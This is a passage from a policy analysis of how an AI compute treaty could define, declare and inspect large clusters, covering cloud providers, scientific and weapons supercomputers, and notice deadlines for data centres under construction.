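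Suppose one company owns two neighboring halls with 60,000 H100s each and no fast link between them. If the treaty counts halls with the same owner as one cluster, it covers all 120,000 chips. If it instead requires a fast link, the halls are separate clusters and it covers neither. Drafters might prefer to count by owner, since the company could lay the missing fiber within months, as Meta did with its five buildings.

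But a rule based on shared investors would also group unrelated machines. Blue Owl's funds have a stake in both Abilene and Hyperion, so the rule could count OpenAI's and Meta's computers as one cluster, even though the companies are rivals and the sites are in different states. Limiting the rule to neighboring halls with the same cluster operator would avoid this. A treaty that bans large clusters might need that limited rule, because a company could otherwise legally build almost all of a banned cluster as separate halls. If a treaty only requires declarations, making the company give notice before it connects the halls is probably enough.

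Machines joined by a fast network should count as one cluster even if they have different owners. Otherwise, a company with 120,000 linked chips could transfer 40,000 to each of three subsidiaries and have nothing to declare. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids states from breaking up or reassigning chips to evade the rules. Counting by network would make such a transfer useless without anyone having to prove its purpose.

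Microsoft's site next to the OpenAI campus at Abilene shows why it matters whether a treaty defines the operator as the company running the buildings or the one running the cluster. Newsday reports that the site will have two buildings, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that they will hold about 1.48 million H100-equivalents in late 2027. If Crusoe ran all ten buildings across the two sites, a treaty based on the building operator could count them as one facility with 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Under a treaty based on the cluster operator, Oracle's machines and Microsoft's would stay separate unless somebody linked them.

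### A state-owned cloud abroad

The possible bases for assigning responsibility conflict most when a government owns the cloud company. Suppose State P owns a company that runs 150,000 H100s in State Q, mostly for customers in State R. Q would be responsible under a rule based on territory, P under one based on ownership, and R under one based on customers.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* covers a similar case by defining a "Host State" as one whose territory contains another state's facilities that are subject to inspection. The state that the facility belongs to can count as the inspected state, and both states may send escorts with the inspectors. It is less clear whether a facility is "of another State" if it belongs to a commercial company that the other state's government owns. An AI treaty would have to settle this, perhaps by setting a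 threshold for government ownership.

When a company from one state runs a cluster in another, the host state should probably make the declaration, because it controls access to the building. But the engineers who assign the machines, and their records, may be in the company's home state, so the home state should have to order the company to hand the records over. If the host state has not joined the treaty, the home state should declare the cluster instead. The home state could then supply a list of chips, but inspectors would still need the host state's permission to count them.

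If P is the one outside the treaty, Q can declare the cluster and regulate the company under Q's law. The draft by Scher and colleagues would bar states outside the agreement from owning or operating AI chips that could be dangerous without supervision, so P would have to sell the cluster or join.

### Cloud providers as reporters

Cloud providers already keep much of the information a government would need. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for them: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules. A provider has data on network links and traffic, as well as billing records that show which machines a customer rented and for how long. It normally doesn't look at customers' code or training data without permission.

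These records are enough to estimate how large a training run could have been. If a customer rents 50,000 H100s for 45 days and uses them at 40% of their peak, the total is

50,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.9 × 10^6 ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A training run of about 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP is below the order's threshold of 10^26 for reporting a model. But the customer could then move the half-trained model to a second provider and use the same amount of compute again, for a total of about 1.5 × 10^26. Heim and colleagues compare this to bank customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid a report. They propose looking at the rate of compute use as well as the total. At 40% of peak performance, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, so a provider that reported every customer using more than that number would report both halves of the run.

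The rate test fails if the customer rents 10,000 chips from each of five providers at once, because each provider's records cover only its own machines, as Ansari notes. Some authority has to add up the reports by customer, and the providers must first establish who the customer really is, since a developer could rent through five shell companies.

Section 4.2(c) of the executive order called for American providers to have this kind of reporting role, but only for foreign customers who trained large models. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to report their own foreign customers to the provider, which would pass the reports on. Otherwise, a developer could avoid being identified by buying through a reseller, because the company that owns the machines may know only whom it bills.

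Under the order's temporary test, a run above 10^26 operations counted only if its cluster also met the three conditions for a reportable cluster. This left a gap even when all the machines were in one building. A foreign customer could have rented a separate cluster of 40,000 H100s for 90 days and, at 40% of peak, done 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The provider would have had nothing to report, because the cluster's capacity was only 4 × 10^19 operations per second, well below the 10^20 threshold. If the same chips had been part of a cluster of 110,000, the provider would arguably have had to report the run. Drafters should therefore leave the cluster test out of any duty that concerns training runs.

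Commerce proposed its rule in January 2024. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, noted that providers would have to decide for themselves whether a customer might be training a covered model. According to the National Law Review, the duty would have applied to "known instances", so a provider that asked few questions might have had little to report. A duty to report every customer with access to more than a set number of linked chips would be easier to enforce, because the provider needs that number to bill the customer. As far as public records show, the rule never took effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, listed it as not enacted in a summary based on a copy from March 2025.

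A rule about foreign customers would not have covered the Colossus deal, because Anthropic is American. No rule about customers covers a developer that uses its own machines, as Meta does. Heim and colleagues would cover such a developer by treating it as its own provider. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) similarly suggests defining "compute provider" broadly enough to include in-house computing.

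### One declaration for each cluster

Even with a clear rule about territory, companies can misunderstand who reports what. Suppose the 120,000 H100s in the cloud company's hall are all on one network, but the company owns 90,000 of them and a customer owns the other 30,000. If each firm reports only its own chips, the government receives two figures below the threshold of 100,000 and may conclude there is nothing to declare. If the two firms and the building's owner each report the whole hall, the figures add up to 360,000.

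Both errors disappear if the cluster operator must report every chip on the network, whoever owns it. The other companies can have smaller duties that help officials check the report. The chip owner would list its chips and their locations, and the building operator would name its tenants and the power it supplies to each. Scher and colleagues want serial numbers in the register where they are available, which would let the treaty body count each chip once even if it appears on several lists.

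The law also needs a fallback for when no firm admits to being the cluster operator. It could require the chip owner to declare the cluster, or the building operator if nobody can identify the owner. Each company would then have a reason to ask the others for written proof that one of them had filed. Scher and Thiergart want inspections as a further check on what large providers report about their sites.

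Two firms may each operate part of one cluster, for example in neighboring buildings joined by a fast link. Each can report its own part under a shared reference number, and the government can apply the threshold to the sum. If the link crosses a border, reporting works the same way, except that the treaty body has to add up the parts.

Roles also change over time. Meta could leave Hyperion after its initial four-year lease, and another company could move its own chips into the same buildings. The old operator should stay responsible for declaring the cluster until a new one accepts that duty or inspectors confirm that the chips have gone. Otherwise, a cluster could drop out of the register during the handover.

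### What a provider can disclose

Companies often keep their tenants' names secret. When Crusoe (2024) announced the first two buildings at Abilene, it described the tenant only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". Companies disclose details of such deals when the law requires it. SpaceX and Anthropic did not disclose the terms of the Colossus deal when they announced it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026), but SpaceX later had to describe the deal to investors in its share prospectus. CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion* gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

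A treaty body doesn't need to know the price, but it may need to know how many chips each customer has. That number is also sensitive, because a competitor could use it to guess when a developer will start training its next model. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have kept companies' answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. That protection was designed for reports to a company's own government. Under a treaty, foreign officials might read the reports, and some of those officials could come from countries with competing companies.

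Governments could limit the risk by sending the treaty body less than they collect themselves.

| Information | National authority | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|
| Location, cluster operator, chips by type, network links | Yes | Yes |
| Serial numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Each customer's share of the chips | Yes, with names | Yes, with a code for each name |
| Detailed records of use | On request | During an investigation |
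| Code, training data, model parameters, prices | No | No |

Each customer would need the same code in every country. If a developer rented 60,000 chips in each of two countries and had a different code in each, the treaty body would see two medium-sized customers instead of one with 120,000 chips. The two governments could agree on a common register of large customers and reveal a customer's name only when its combined total passes a threshold.

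Privacy law is probably a smaller obstacle than contracts. Heim and colleagues note that rules such as the European Union's data protection law mainly protect individuals, while the customers who train the largest models are companies. Providers would still have to state in their terms of service what they collect and who may see it.

A provider's records don't show some facts about a run, such as which data the developer used. Many recent chips, including the H100, have protected areas that might let the developer prove one fact about a run without revealing the rest. In 2024 Heim and colleagues found that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Without them, a provider can tell inspectors how much computing the developer could have done, but inspectors have to ask the developer about its purpose.

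## Scientific supercomputers and national laboratories

Some of the largest computers belong to governments, which use them for science and weapons research. The best-known list of these machines is TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year. The list would make a poor register of facilities for a treaty to cover, because it ranks machines on a kind of arithmetic that AI training hardly uses. A machine's rank is therefore a weak indication of whether it would pass an AI threshold.

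### Why scientists count in 64 bits

In the TOP500 test, a computer solves a huge system of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. A 16-bit number holds about three. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers because each step starts from the previous result, so rounding errors can build up. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) describes a turbulence simulation that ran for 1.5 million steps and kept 64-bit arithmetic for its most critical calculations.

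Neural networks tolerate rounding much better than simulations do, so developers can train them using numbers that have fewer bits. American officials had simulations in mind when they based their 2006 export formula on 64-bit arithmetic. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that 64-bit performance was the most meaningful measure for high-performance computing.

LineShine, in Shenzhen, has led the TOP500 since June 2026, with a score of 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second. Its theoretical peak is about 2.7 × 10^18 at 64 bits and 1.1 × 10^19 at 16 bits. The 16-bit peak is equal to that of only about 11,000 H100s. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, has a 16-bit peak about four times as high.

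The list also has gaps because taking part is voluntary. Chinese national laboratories and a major center at the University of Illinois do not submit results, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*. LineShine was not on the list until it entered in first place.

### Which machines reach 10^20

El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory hardware page lists 46,080 AMD MI300A chips. AMD rates each at 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost the same as an H100, and at twice that for 8 bits. Without sparsity, the machine's capacity is

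46,080 × 980.6 × 10^12 ≈ 4.5 × 10^19 at 16 bits, and
46,080 × 1,961.2 × 10^12 ≈ 9.0 × 10^19 at 8 bits.

El Capitan falls 10% short of the executive order's threshold at 8-bit precision. With sparsity, its 8-bit performance doubles to 1.8 × 10^20 operations per second, well above the threshold.

The next table gives the same calculation for six machines on the November 2026 list, in units of 10^18 operations per second. The threshold is 100 in these units.

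| Machine | TOP500 rank | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 8-bit with sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 1 | 2.7 | 11 | 40 (integers) | No rating |
| El Capitan (US) | 2 | 2.8 | 45 | 90 | 181 |
| Frontier (US) | 3 | 2.1 | 14 | 14 (integers) | No rating |
| Aurora (US) | 4 | 2.0 | 53 | 107 (integers) | No rating |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 5 | 1.2 | 23 | 47 | 93 |
| Eagle (Microsoft, US) | 7 | 0.8 | 14 | 28 | 57 |

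(For JUPITER and Eagle, the number of chips follows from the core counts that TOP500 publishes. JUPITER's 4,801,344 cores correspond to 23,536 Nvidia superchips with 204 cores each, and Eagle's 2,073,600 to about 14,400 H100s.)

None of the six passes at 16 bits. At 8 bits without sparsity, only Aurora does, and its case is doubtful. Aurora is at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois and has 63,744 Intel chips, each with 128 cores. According to Intel, a core can perform 8,192 operations on 8-bit integers per clock cycle. The chips' top clock speed is 1.6 billion cycles per second, so the total is

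63,744 × 128 × 8,192 × 1.6 × 10^9 ≈ 1.07 × 10^20.

This figure has two problems. Intel considers 8-bit integers useful for running a finished model but too imprecise for training one, and the executive order counted capacity "for training AI". The chips also may not be able to run at full speed, because the operators can lower the clock to keep within power limits (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, *Aurora*, 2025). The 64-bit peak in the TOP500 implies a clock of at most 0.95 billion cycles per second, which would reduce the 8-bit total to about 6.3 × 10^19. Aurora is below the threshold whenever its clock is under about 1.5 billion cycles per second.

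A different benchmark on the same machines, which uses mostly short numbers and is closer to AI work, supports the lower figure. Открытые системы's *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade report, gives scores, in units of 10^18, of 16.7 for El Capitan, 11.6 for Aurora and 11.4 for Frontier. Aurora and Frontier scored almost the same, even though Aurora's theoretical 16-bit capacity is almost four times Frontier's. LineShine entered this ranking in June in fourth place, with 7.9.

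American laboratories will probably pass the threshold soon, if they haven't already. In October 2025, the Department of Energy and Nvidia announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne with 100,000 Blackwell chips. At about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second each, the chips would together reach 2.5 × 10^20, so the choice of number format would no longer matter.

### One laboratory, three machines

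El Capitan is close enough to the threshold for its neighbors to matter. Livermore has two smaller machines with the same chips, Tuolumne with 4,608 and rzAdams with 512. With Tuolumne, the laboratory's 8-bit total is 9.94 × 10^19, still just short. With rzAdams as well, it is

51,200 × 1,961.2 × 10^12 ≈ 1.004 × 10^20.

A treaty that added up everything on the campus would therefore cover Livermore because of a single cabinet of chips. The three machines are in separate security zones and presumably have no fast link between them, so a test based on network links would leave all three out.

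The result also depends on which of the laboratory's chip counts is right. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists the same 11,520 nodes for El Capitan but only 44,544 chips, which would fill 11,136 nodes. The lower chip count reduces the campus total to 9.7 × 10^19, below the threshold. The TOP500 core count implies a third figure, 45,000 chips. The machine may have grown between counts.

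The speed ratings differ by more. Livermore's hardware page gives El Capitan a 16-bit peak of 1.8 × 10^19, only 40% of what AMD's data sheet implies. Neither Livermore nor AMD has a motive to mislead, and the machine is one of the best documented in the world. A treaty body would have to expect similar discrepancies in honest declarations, which is another reason to keep its own table of chip ratings.

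### "Every supercomputer" and the American definition

MIRI's much lower threshold clearly covers all of these machines. Its list of covered clusters, on the If Anyone Builds It website, includes "every supercomputer". Even rzAdams, which fills one cabinet, has about 32 times as much computing power as the draft's limit.

The draft's definition of an AI chip might not cover LineShine's processors. It covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and may extend to other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. LineShine has no GPUs or other separate AI chips, but its main processors have built-in matrix units. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* presents this design as a way to run AI without GPUs. A treaty that counted only GPUs and similar accelerators would count none of the top-ranked supercomputer's capacity.

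The draft doesn't define "supercomputer", but American export rules do. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least

- 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) at 64 bits, or
- 200 petaflops at 32 bits,

within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet or less. That is the volume of 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet, which would take up 6,400 square feet of floor. The space can include gaps between racks and can extend over several floors.

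Limiting the volume avoids questions about networks or owners. When officials wrote the rule, they could probably reasonably assume that a simulation needed its processors close together. But chips have become so dense that the limit hardly restricts anything. One El Capitan cabinet has 32 petaflops at 64 bits, so four cabinets are enough to reach the rule's computing threshold, and the rule allows space for about 400.

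The capacity figures now decide most cases, and they can give strange results. El Dorado, El Capitan's sister machine at Sandia National Laboratories, was the 33rd-fastest machine in the world in November 2024. It has a capacity of 96.3 petaflops at 64 bits and 127.2 at 32 bits, so it isn't a supercomputer under this definition. MIRI's draft would cover it, because its 1,536 chips have nearly a hundred times the draft's threshold capacity.

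A density test also gives operators a reason to spread their machines out. To get LineShine below 100 petaflops per 6,400 square feet, its owner would have to spread the racks over about 175,000 square feet, the floor area of a large data center. An extra 100 meters of fiber would delay a message by half a microsecond, compared with the 1.07 microseconds a single hop in LineShine's network takes now. That could slow some simulations but would barely affect AI training.

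Officials could respond by counting only the volume of the racks, not the space between them. Spreading out the hardware would then be nearly useless, because 400 racks with one El Capitan node in each would still reach 100.3 petaflops. However, the rule would test capacity per rack, which has little to do with whether the racks work together.

The definition also counts 64-bit arithmetic, which is the wrong kind for an AI treaty. A chip designer could leave out the 64-bit circuits and use the space for 8-bit ones. Counting 32-bit arithmetic instead limits this loophole, but only as long as AI chips remain reasonably fast at 32 bits.

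### Should science be exempt?

Supporters of an exemption can point out that scientific machines are small compared with the largest AI clusters. At 16-bit precision, the five fastest supercomputers on the TOP500 list together equal about 150,000 H100s, a tenth of Colossus 2. A treaty aimed at the largest AI projects would lose little by leaving them out.

Scientific supercomputers also do work that few people would want to interrupt. Researchers on LineShine have simulated earthquakes, the global climate at a resolution of one kilometer, and a brain with 86 billion neurons. Inspections could take time away from such projects, and scientists from many institutions might have to explain their computing jobs to foreign officials. AI companies hardly need fast 64-bit arithmetic, so a laboratory's decision to pay for chips that have it is some evidence that it plans to use them for science.

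But these chips are also good at training AI models. An MI300A is nearly equivalent to an H100 for this purpose. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, El Capitan could do 10^24 operations in about 15 hours, reaching the limit at which MIRI's draft would ban a training run. It could reach the order's reporting threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in about two months. These times assume that its software runs AI training as efficiently as a commercial cluster's, which nobody seems to have shown at full scale.

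Laboratories have started to use their supercomputers for AI. Argonne's computing facility lists machine learning as one of three purposes that shaped Aurora's design, along with simulation and data science. On LineShine, researchers have trained models with billions of parameters to predict how atoms interact, and a drug-discovery project uses reinforcement learning to search 10 trillion possible compounds. None of this work is close to training a leading language model, but someone who looked only at the hardware could not tell them apart.

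An exemption would also need a definition of science. A place on the TOP500 can't be the test, because the list includes commercial machines. Microsoft's Eagle, part of a commercial cloud, is seventh, and the Italian oil company Eni owns the sixth and eighth. Exempting government laboratories instead would let a state put its secret AI project in one. Exempting particular jobs would require inspectors to see what each job is, which the exemption is meant to avoid. AI and simulation also increasingly run within the same job. For example, LineShine's climate model uses neural networks for parts of the atmosphere and ocean.

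Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a laboratory does not have to declare the most dangerous chemicals if it makes less than 100 grams of them a year for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals. The exemption depends on purpose, but the small quantity limits the damage if a laboratory lies about it. An AI treaty with a low threshold could similarly let universities have somewhat larger clusters than other owners, though El Capitan would be far too large for any such allowance.

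A treaty with a threshold of 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision may not need an exemption for scientific supercomputers. None of the six machines in the table reaches that threshold. Solstice would, but an open-science laboratory that already publishes its chip counts would lose little by declaring them.

### Machines that do weapons work

The El Capitan supercomputer is used mainly to help maintain America's nuclear weapons, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). The United States stopped testing warheads in 1992 and has relied on simulations since. The simulation programs and their results are among the country's most closely guarded secrets, and even a log of what kinds of jobs the machine runs, and when, might reveal something about weapons design. No American government is likely to let Chinese inspectors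 monitor the machine, and China would presumably refuse similar inspections at its own weapons laboratories.

The hardware is much less secret. Livermore publishes El Capitan's node count, memory, network speed, number of cabinets (90) and peak power (36 megawatts), which is most of what a treaty declaration would contain. Other sites may disclose less. Dongarra notes that the manufacturer and manufacturing process of LineShine's processor are not public. Intelligence agencies probably have machines that appear on no list.

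Drafters have four main options for machines like these.

| Arrangement | What inspectors can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Nothing | The state can train any model on the exempt machine |
| Declaration without inspection | The figures, against public records and power use | The state can understate the chips or upgrade them in secret |
| Managed access | The number and type of chips | Inspectors don't learn what the machine computes |
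| Separate AI partition | The AI machine, in full | The closed machine may still be able to train models |

Nuclear inspections provide a precedent for an exemption. Under its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States can keep inspectors out of activities of "direct national security significance", and it decides which activities qualify. This exemption did little harm because everyone already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons, and the inspections there were mostly symbolic. But an AI treaty would apply to the United States and China because they are the leading developers, so an exemption that either could extend to any building would remove much of the treaty's value.

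A declaration still has some value without inspection, because other states could compare the declared chips with satellite images of the cooling equipment and with sales records. They would probably notice if a site that had declared 36 megawatts was using 100, but they would be less likely to notice if a laboratory replaced its chips with newer ones that did several times as much work on the same power.

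Managed access lets inspectors in but gives the host control over what they see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for challenge inspections, a state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and have inspectors pick a random sample of buildings instead of visiting them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way.

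Inspectors could check El Capitan's chips during planned maintenance. Staff would stop all jobs, clear the memory and disconnect the storage. Inspectors would then choose 20 of the 90 cabinets at random and check the chips in each against the declared 512. If the laboratory had secretly put faster chips in ten cabinets, inspectors would have about a 93% chance of finding at least one of those cabinets. They would also have to look for undeclared cabinets in neighboring rooms, which a weapons laboratory might find harder to accept than the count.

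But a count doesn't show what the machine does after the inspectors leave. This doesn't matter much if the treaty only requires states to declare their capacity. Under a ban like MIRI's, it would be a serious gap, since one night is enough for a forbidden run. The If Anyone Builds It notes on the draft would let data centers continue non-AI work as long as monitors can confirm that they do nothing else. At a weapons laboratory, monitors would need a device that can rule out AI training without revealing anything about the simulation. Nobody appears to have demonstrated one that both a weapons designer and a rival government would trust.

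The fourth option is to keep AI on a separate machine that inspectors can examine freely. Livermore already divides its work in a similar way. El Capitan runs classified jobs, while Tuolumne is available for open research, according to AMD's *El Capitan Takes Exascale Computing to New Heights*. But both machines have the same chips, so a promise to train models only on Tuolumne would be as hard to verify as any other promise about El Capitan.

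The separation would be more convincing if the closed machine had chips that were bad at AI. Suppose El Capitan's chips were no faster at 16 or 8 bits than at 64. Its capacity would fall to

46,080 × 122.6 × 10^12 ≈ 5.6 × 10^18 operations per second,

or about 5,700 H100s at 16 bits. That is an eighth of its real capacity and far below the order's threshold, but still more than 350 times MIRI's limit. The laboratory would also have to give up the short formats that now speed up some of its own simulations. And it might have trouble finding a supplier, because chipmakers are combining the two kinds of arithmetic more closely. The MI300A has 24 ordinary processor cores and 228 GPU units in a single package, so even the draft notes' suggestion of keeping AI chips apart from other chips would be impossible to follow there.

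For a treaty based on declarations, the best choice is probably managed access for weapons laboratories and full inspections for open-science machines. Under managed access, other states would get a reasonably reliable count, and the laboratory would reveal little that it hasn't already published. A treaty that bans training runs as small as 10^24 operations would need more than managed access. Nuclear-armed states would have to replace their weapons computers with much smaller ones, accept monitoring that they have strong reasons to resist, or persuade each other to tolerate a few machines that nobody can check.

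## Clusters under construction, expanded or reconfigured

A definition has to fit sites that are still growing as well as finished machines such as El Capitan. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, went from cleared land to about a million H100-equivalents in 29 months, and it ran AI jobs for at least the last 13. A treaty has to specify when such a site becomes a covered facility and which later changes a state must report.

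### The stages of a large build

The table follows Abilene's first building, which holds about 127,000 H100-equivalents. The last column gives the time remaining until late September 2025, when the building was probably in full operation.

| Stage | Date | Time before full operation |
|---|---|---|
| Substation | Built in 2022, expanded in 2024 | About 3 years |
| Land clearing | End of May 2024 | 16 months |
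| Permit application for a gas power plant | January 2025 | 8 months |
| Finished roof | Early 2025 (estimate) | 5 to 8 months |
| Power on | By June 2025 | At least 3 months |
| First racks of chips | June 2025 | 3 months |
| Network commissioning | Between June and September 2025 | Up to 3 months |
| First training jobs | By September 30, 2025 | Little or none |

The dates for power, racks and first jobs come from Crusoe (2025), the company that built the site. The permit application date comes from Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing sites. The roof date is an estimate based on Epoch AI's rule of thumb, which usually allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

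Sixteen months is fast for the large sites that Epoch AI tracks, which take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The stages also don't follow a fixed order. Abilene had a substation two years before the land for these buildings was cleared, and the application for the gas plant came more than seven months after the clearing.

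### When the site becomes a covered facility

An early trigger gives inspectors more warning, but it also produces more declarations about sites that never open or that open as something else.

A permit application is about the earliest practical trigger for declaring a cluster. The air permit application for Abilene's first two buildings includes blueprints. But Epoch AI points out that plans can change even after construction begins. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft is now developing the adjacent land, so an early declaration could have named the wrong user. The town of Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has another project, has banned future data centers. Errors in a declaration are easy to correct, but if a treaty capped each country's capacity, a state might declare sites it didn't intend to build in order to claim a larger share.

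The figures are also rough at this stage, because until the chips arrive a state can report only a design capacity, which depends on what the company buys. A building with 100 megawatts can hold about 50,000 of the Nvidia Blackwell chips used at Abilene, or 127,000 H100-equivalents. With 40,000 Rubin chips, it would have 160,000 H100-equivalents.

The start of construction is firmer evidence, because companies probably abandon fewer projects once they have paid for groundwork. Epoch AI can date land clearing and new roofs from free satellite images, so other states could check whether a declaration was late. They would find it harder to tell whether a half-built shell will hold AI chips or ordinary servers.

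A grid connection is a poor trigger for declaring a cluster because it can come too early or too late. At Abilene it would have come in 2022, long before there was anything to declare. At another site, a company that generates its own power could run a large cluster for months without any grid connection. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes Abilene as starting on gas turbines and connecting to the grid later to expand. However, Epoch AI's record of the site suggests that the old substation could power the first two buildings, so the gas may have mattered less than planned.

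If chip delivery triggers declaration, very few declarations should be false, since hardly anyone would order billions of dollars' worth of chips for a building that might not open. But this trigger gives little warning. Epoch AI thinks three months was enough to install all 50,000 chips in Abilene's first building. If the racks arrived at a steady pace, the building passed 100,000 H100-equivalents in early September, less than three months after the first delivery.

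Under a link test, chips become one cluster when their network is commissioned, but this happens indoors and outsiders can see little of it. Waiting for the first job gives no warning and also depends on what "operational" means. On September 30, 2025, Crusoe announced that Abilene's first phase was up and running. That phase has two buildings, but Epoch AI concluded from satellite images that only one was finished by then and dates the other to late December. Some companies count from the day a site draws power and others from the day its cluster comes online. At Abilene, this ambiguity makes a difference of three months and 127,000 H100-equivalents.

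A treaty could use two triggers. When construction starts on a building meant for a cluster above the threshold, the state would send a short notice giving the location, planned power and expected opening date. When the first chips arrive, the site would become a covered facility, subject to the full declaration and inspections. False notices would do little harm, because a notice alone would not trigger those duties. Because the planned size would count, an operator also couldn't avoid coverage by pausing installation just below the threshold until an inspector had left.

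### How much notice existing rules require

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets its strictest deadlines for Schedule 1 chemicals, which have almost no peaceful use. Under the Verification Annex, a state must send the OPCW the location and a detailed technical description of a new Schedule 1 facility at least 180 days before it begins operating. The state and the OPCW must also agree on inspection procedures before the facility opens. The state must give another 180 days' notice of any planned change to the declared details, and must report each year's planned production 90 days before the year begins.

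These deadlines are workable partly because the facilities are few and very small. A state's main Schedule 1 facility can't have a reaction vessel larger than 100 liters. For AI, a 180-day deadline would suit a new building, which takes more than a year to build, but it would be very slow for a new batch of chips or a new fiber link.

For Schedules 2 and 3 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state declares the activities it anticipates at least 60 days before the calendar year starts. It can add later plans with five days' notice. A large AI site can quickly outgrow an annual forecast. Abilene began 2026 with about 255,000 H100-equivalents and had four times as many by November.

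The timetable for first inspections would be a bigger problem. The OPCW can take up to a year to inspect a new Schedule 2 site after the state first declares its activity. In a year, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak could perform

100,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

That is more than the 10^27 at which both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban a training run.

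Nuclear safeguards require information much earlier. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, originally asked for a new facility's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. According to IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a later rule, modified Code 3.1, now has states submit design information as soon as they decide to build a facility or authorize construction, whichever comes first. The state then adds detail as the design develops, through to commissioning.

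Iran stopped applying the modified code in February 2021. The IAEA maintains that the code is a legal obligation, which would mean that Iran can't suspend it on its own. The IAEA adds that no other country with significant nuclear activities and the same kind of safeguards agreement has stopped applying it. Iran has since announced new reactors, and the IAEA has received no early design information for any of them.

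When a country declares a facility late, inspectors can lose the chance to check it. Iran declared a uranium-enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, the same day the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel's bombing campaign began that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

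If Iran had submitted the design when it decided to build the plant, the IAEA would probably have had its location on record years earlier. The case is an imperfect test of the rule, because a war prevented the inspection and Iran has refused access since. It also shows that a state can ignore a deadline for early notice, and that inspectors may not find out until the building is finished.

In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rolling notices in the Federal Register. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company would report any qualifying activity that it planned for the next six months. Because these periods overlap, a settled plan would first be reported three to six months before the activity. Officials would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything still unclear. For seven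 quarters after a quarter with something to report, the company would also have to confirm when it had nothing new.

Rolling notices make delays easy to report. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to complete all eight buildings at Abilene by mid-2026, but the last two probably opened in November. A company filing quarterly would only have had to change the date in its next notice. The proposal's weak point is that it lists "developing" as a qualifying activity without defining it. Development could start when land is cleared or when the first rack is installed.

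The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice before any chips move. The treaty body must approve the move, and inspectors may watch it. The treaty body would also track new chips from the factory to a declared facility, so it would learn of a cluster when someone ordered the hardware, even if nobody had reported the building.

Applied to Abilene's first building, these deadlines are more than a year apart.

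| Rule | Notice due | Warning before full operation |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Code 3.1: decision to build | Before June 2024 | More than 16 months |
| Schedule 2: 60 days before the year | November 2, 2024 | 11 months |
| Original Code 3.1: 180 days before material (here, chips) arrives | December 2024 | 9 months |
| Schedule 1: 180 days before operation | End of March 2025 | 6 months |
| Commerce proposal: quarterly, six months ahead | April 15, 2025 | 5 months |
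| Scher and colleagues: 14 days before chips move | Mid-May to mid-June 2025 | About 4 months |

(The date for the Commerce proposal assumes that only a cluster above 10^20 operations per second counts. If "developing" includes construction, the company would have had to report much earlier.)

Even the shortest of these warnings gives inspectors time to arrive before the building is full. The longer ones mainly give a treaty body time to plan its inspections and other governments time to object before a company has spent its money. This extra time matters more for a treaty that bans large clusters than for one that only registers them.

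### Changes after opening

An operator can multiply a hall's capacity by replacing its chips. On the figures used earlier, an H100 needs about 1.2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and a Rubin about 2.5. A Rubin is four times as fast at 16 bits, so a hall that switches from H100s to Rubins nearly doubles its 16-bit capacity on the same power. Its 8-bit capacity more than quadruples. The building looks the same from outside, and its electricity bill doesn't change. A duty to report new construction would not cover this change, so a treaty also needs a duty to report new chips.

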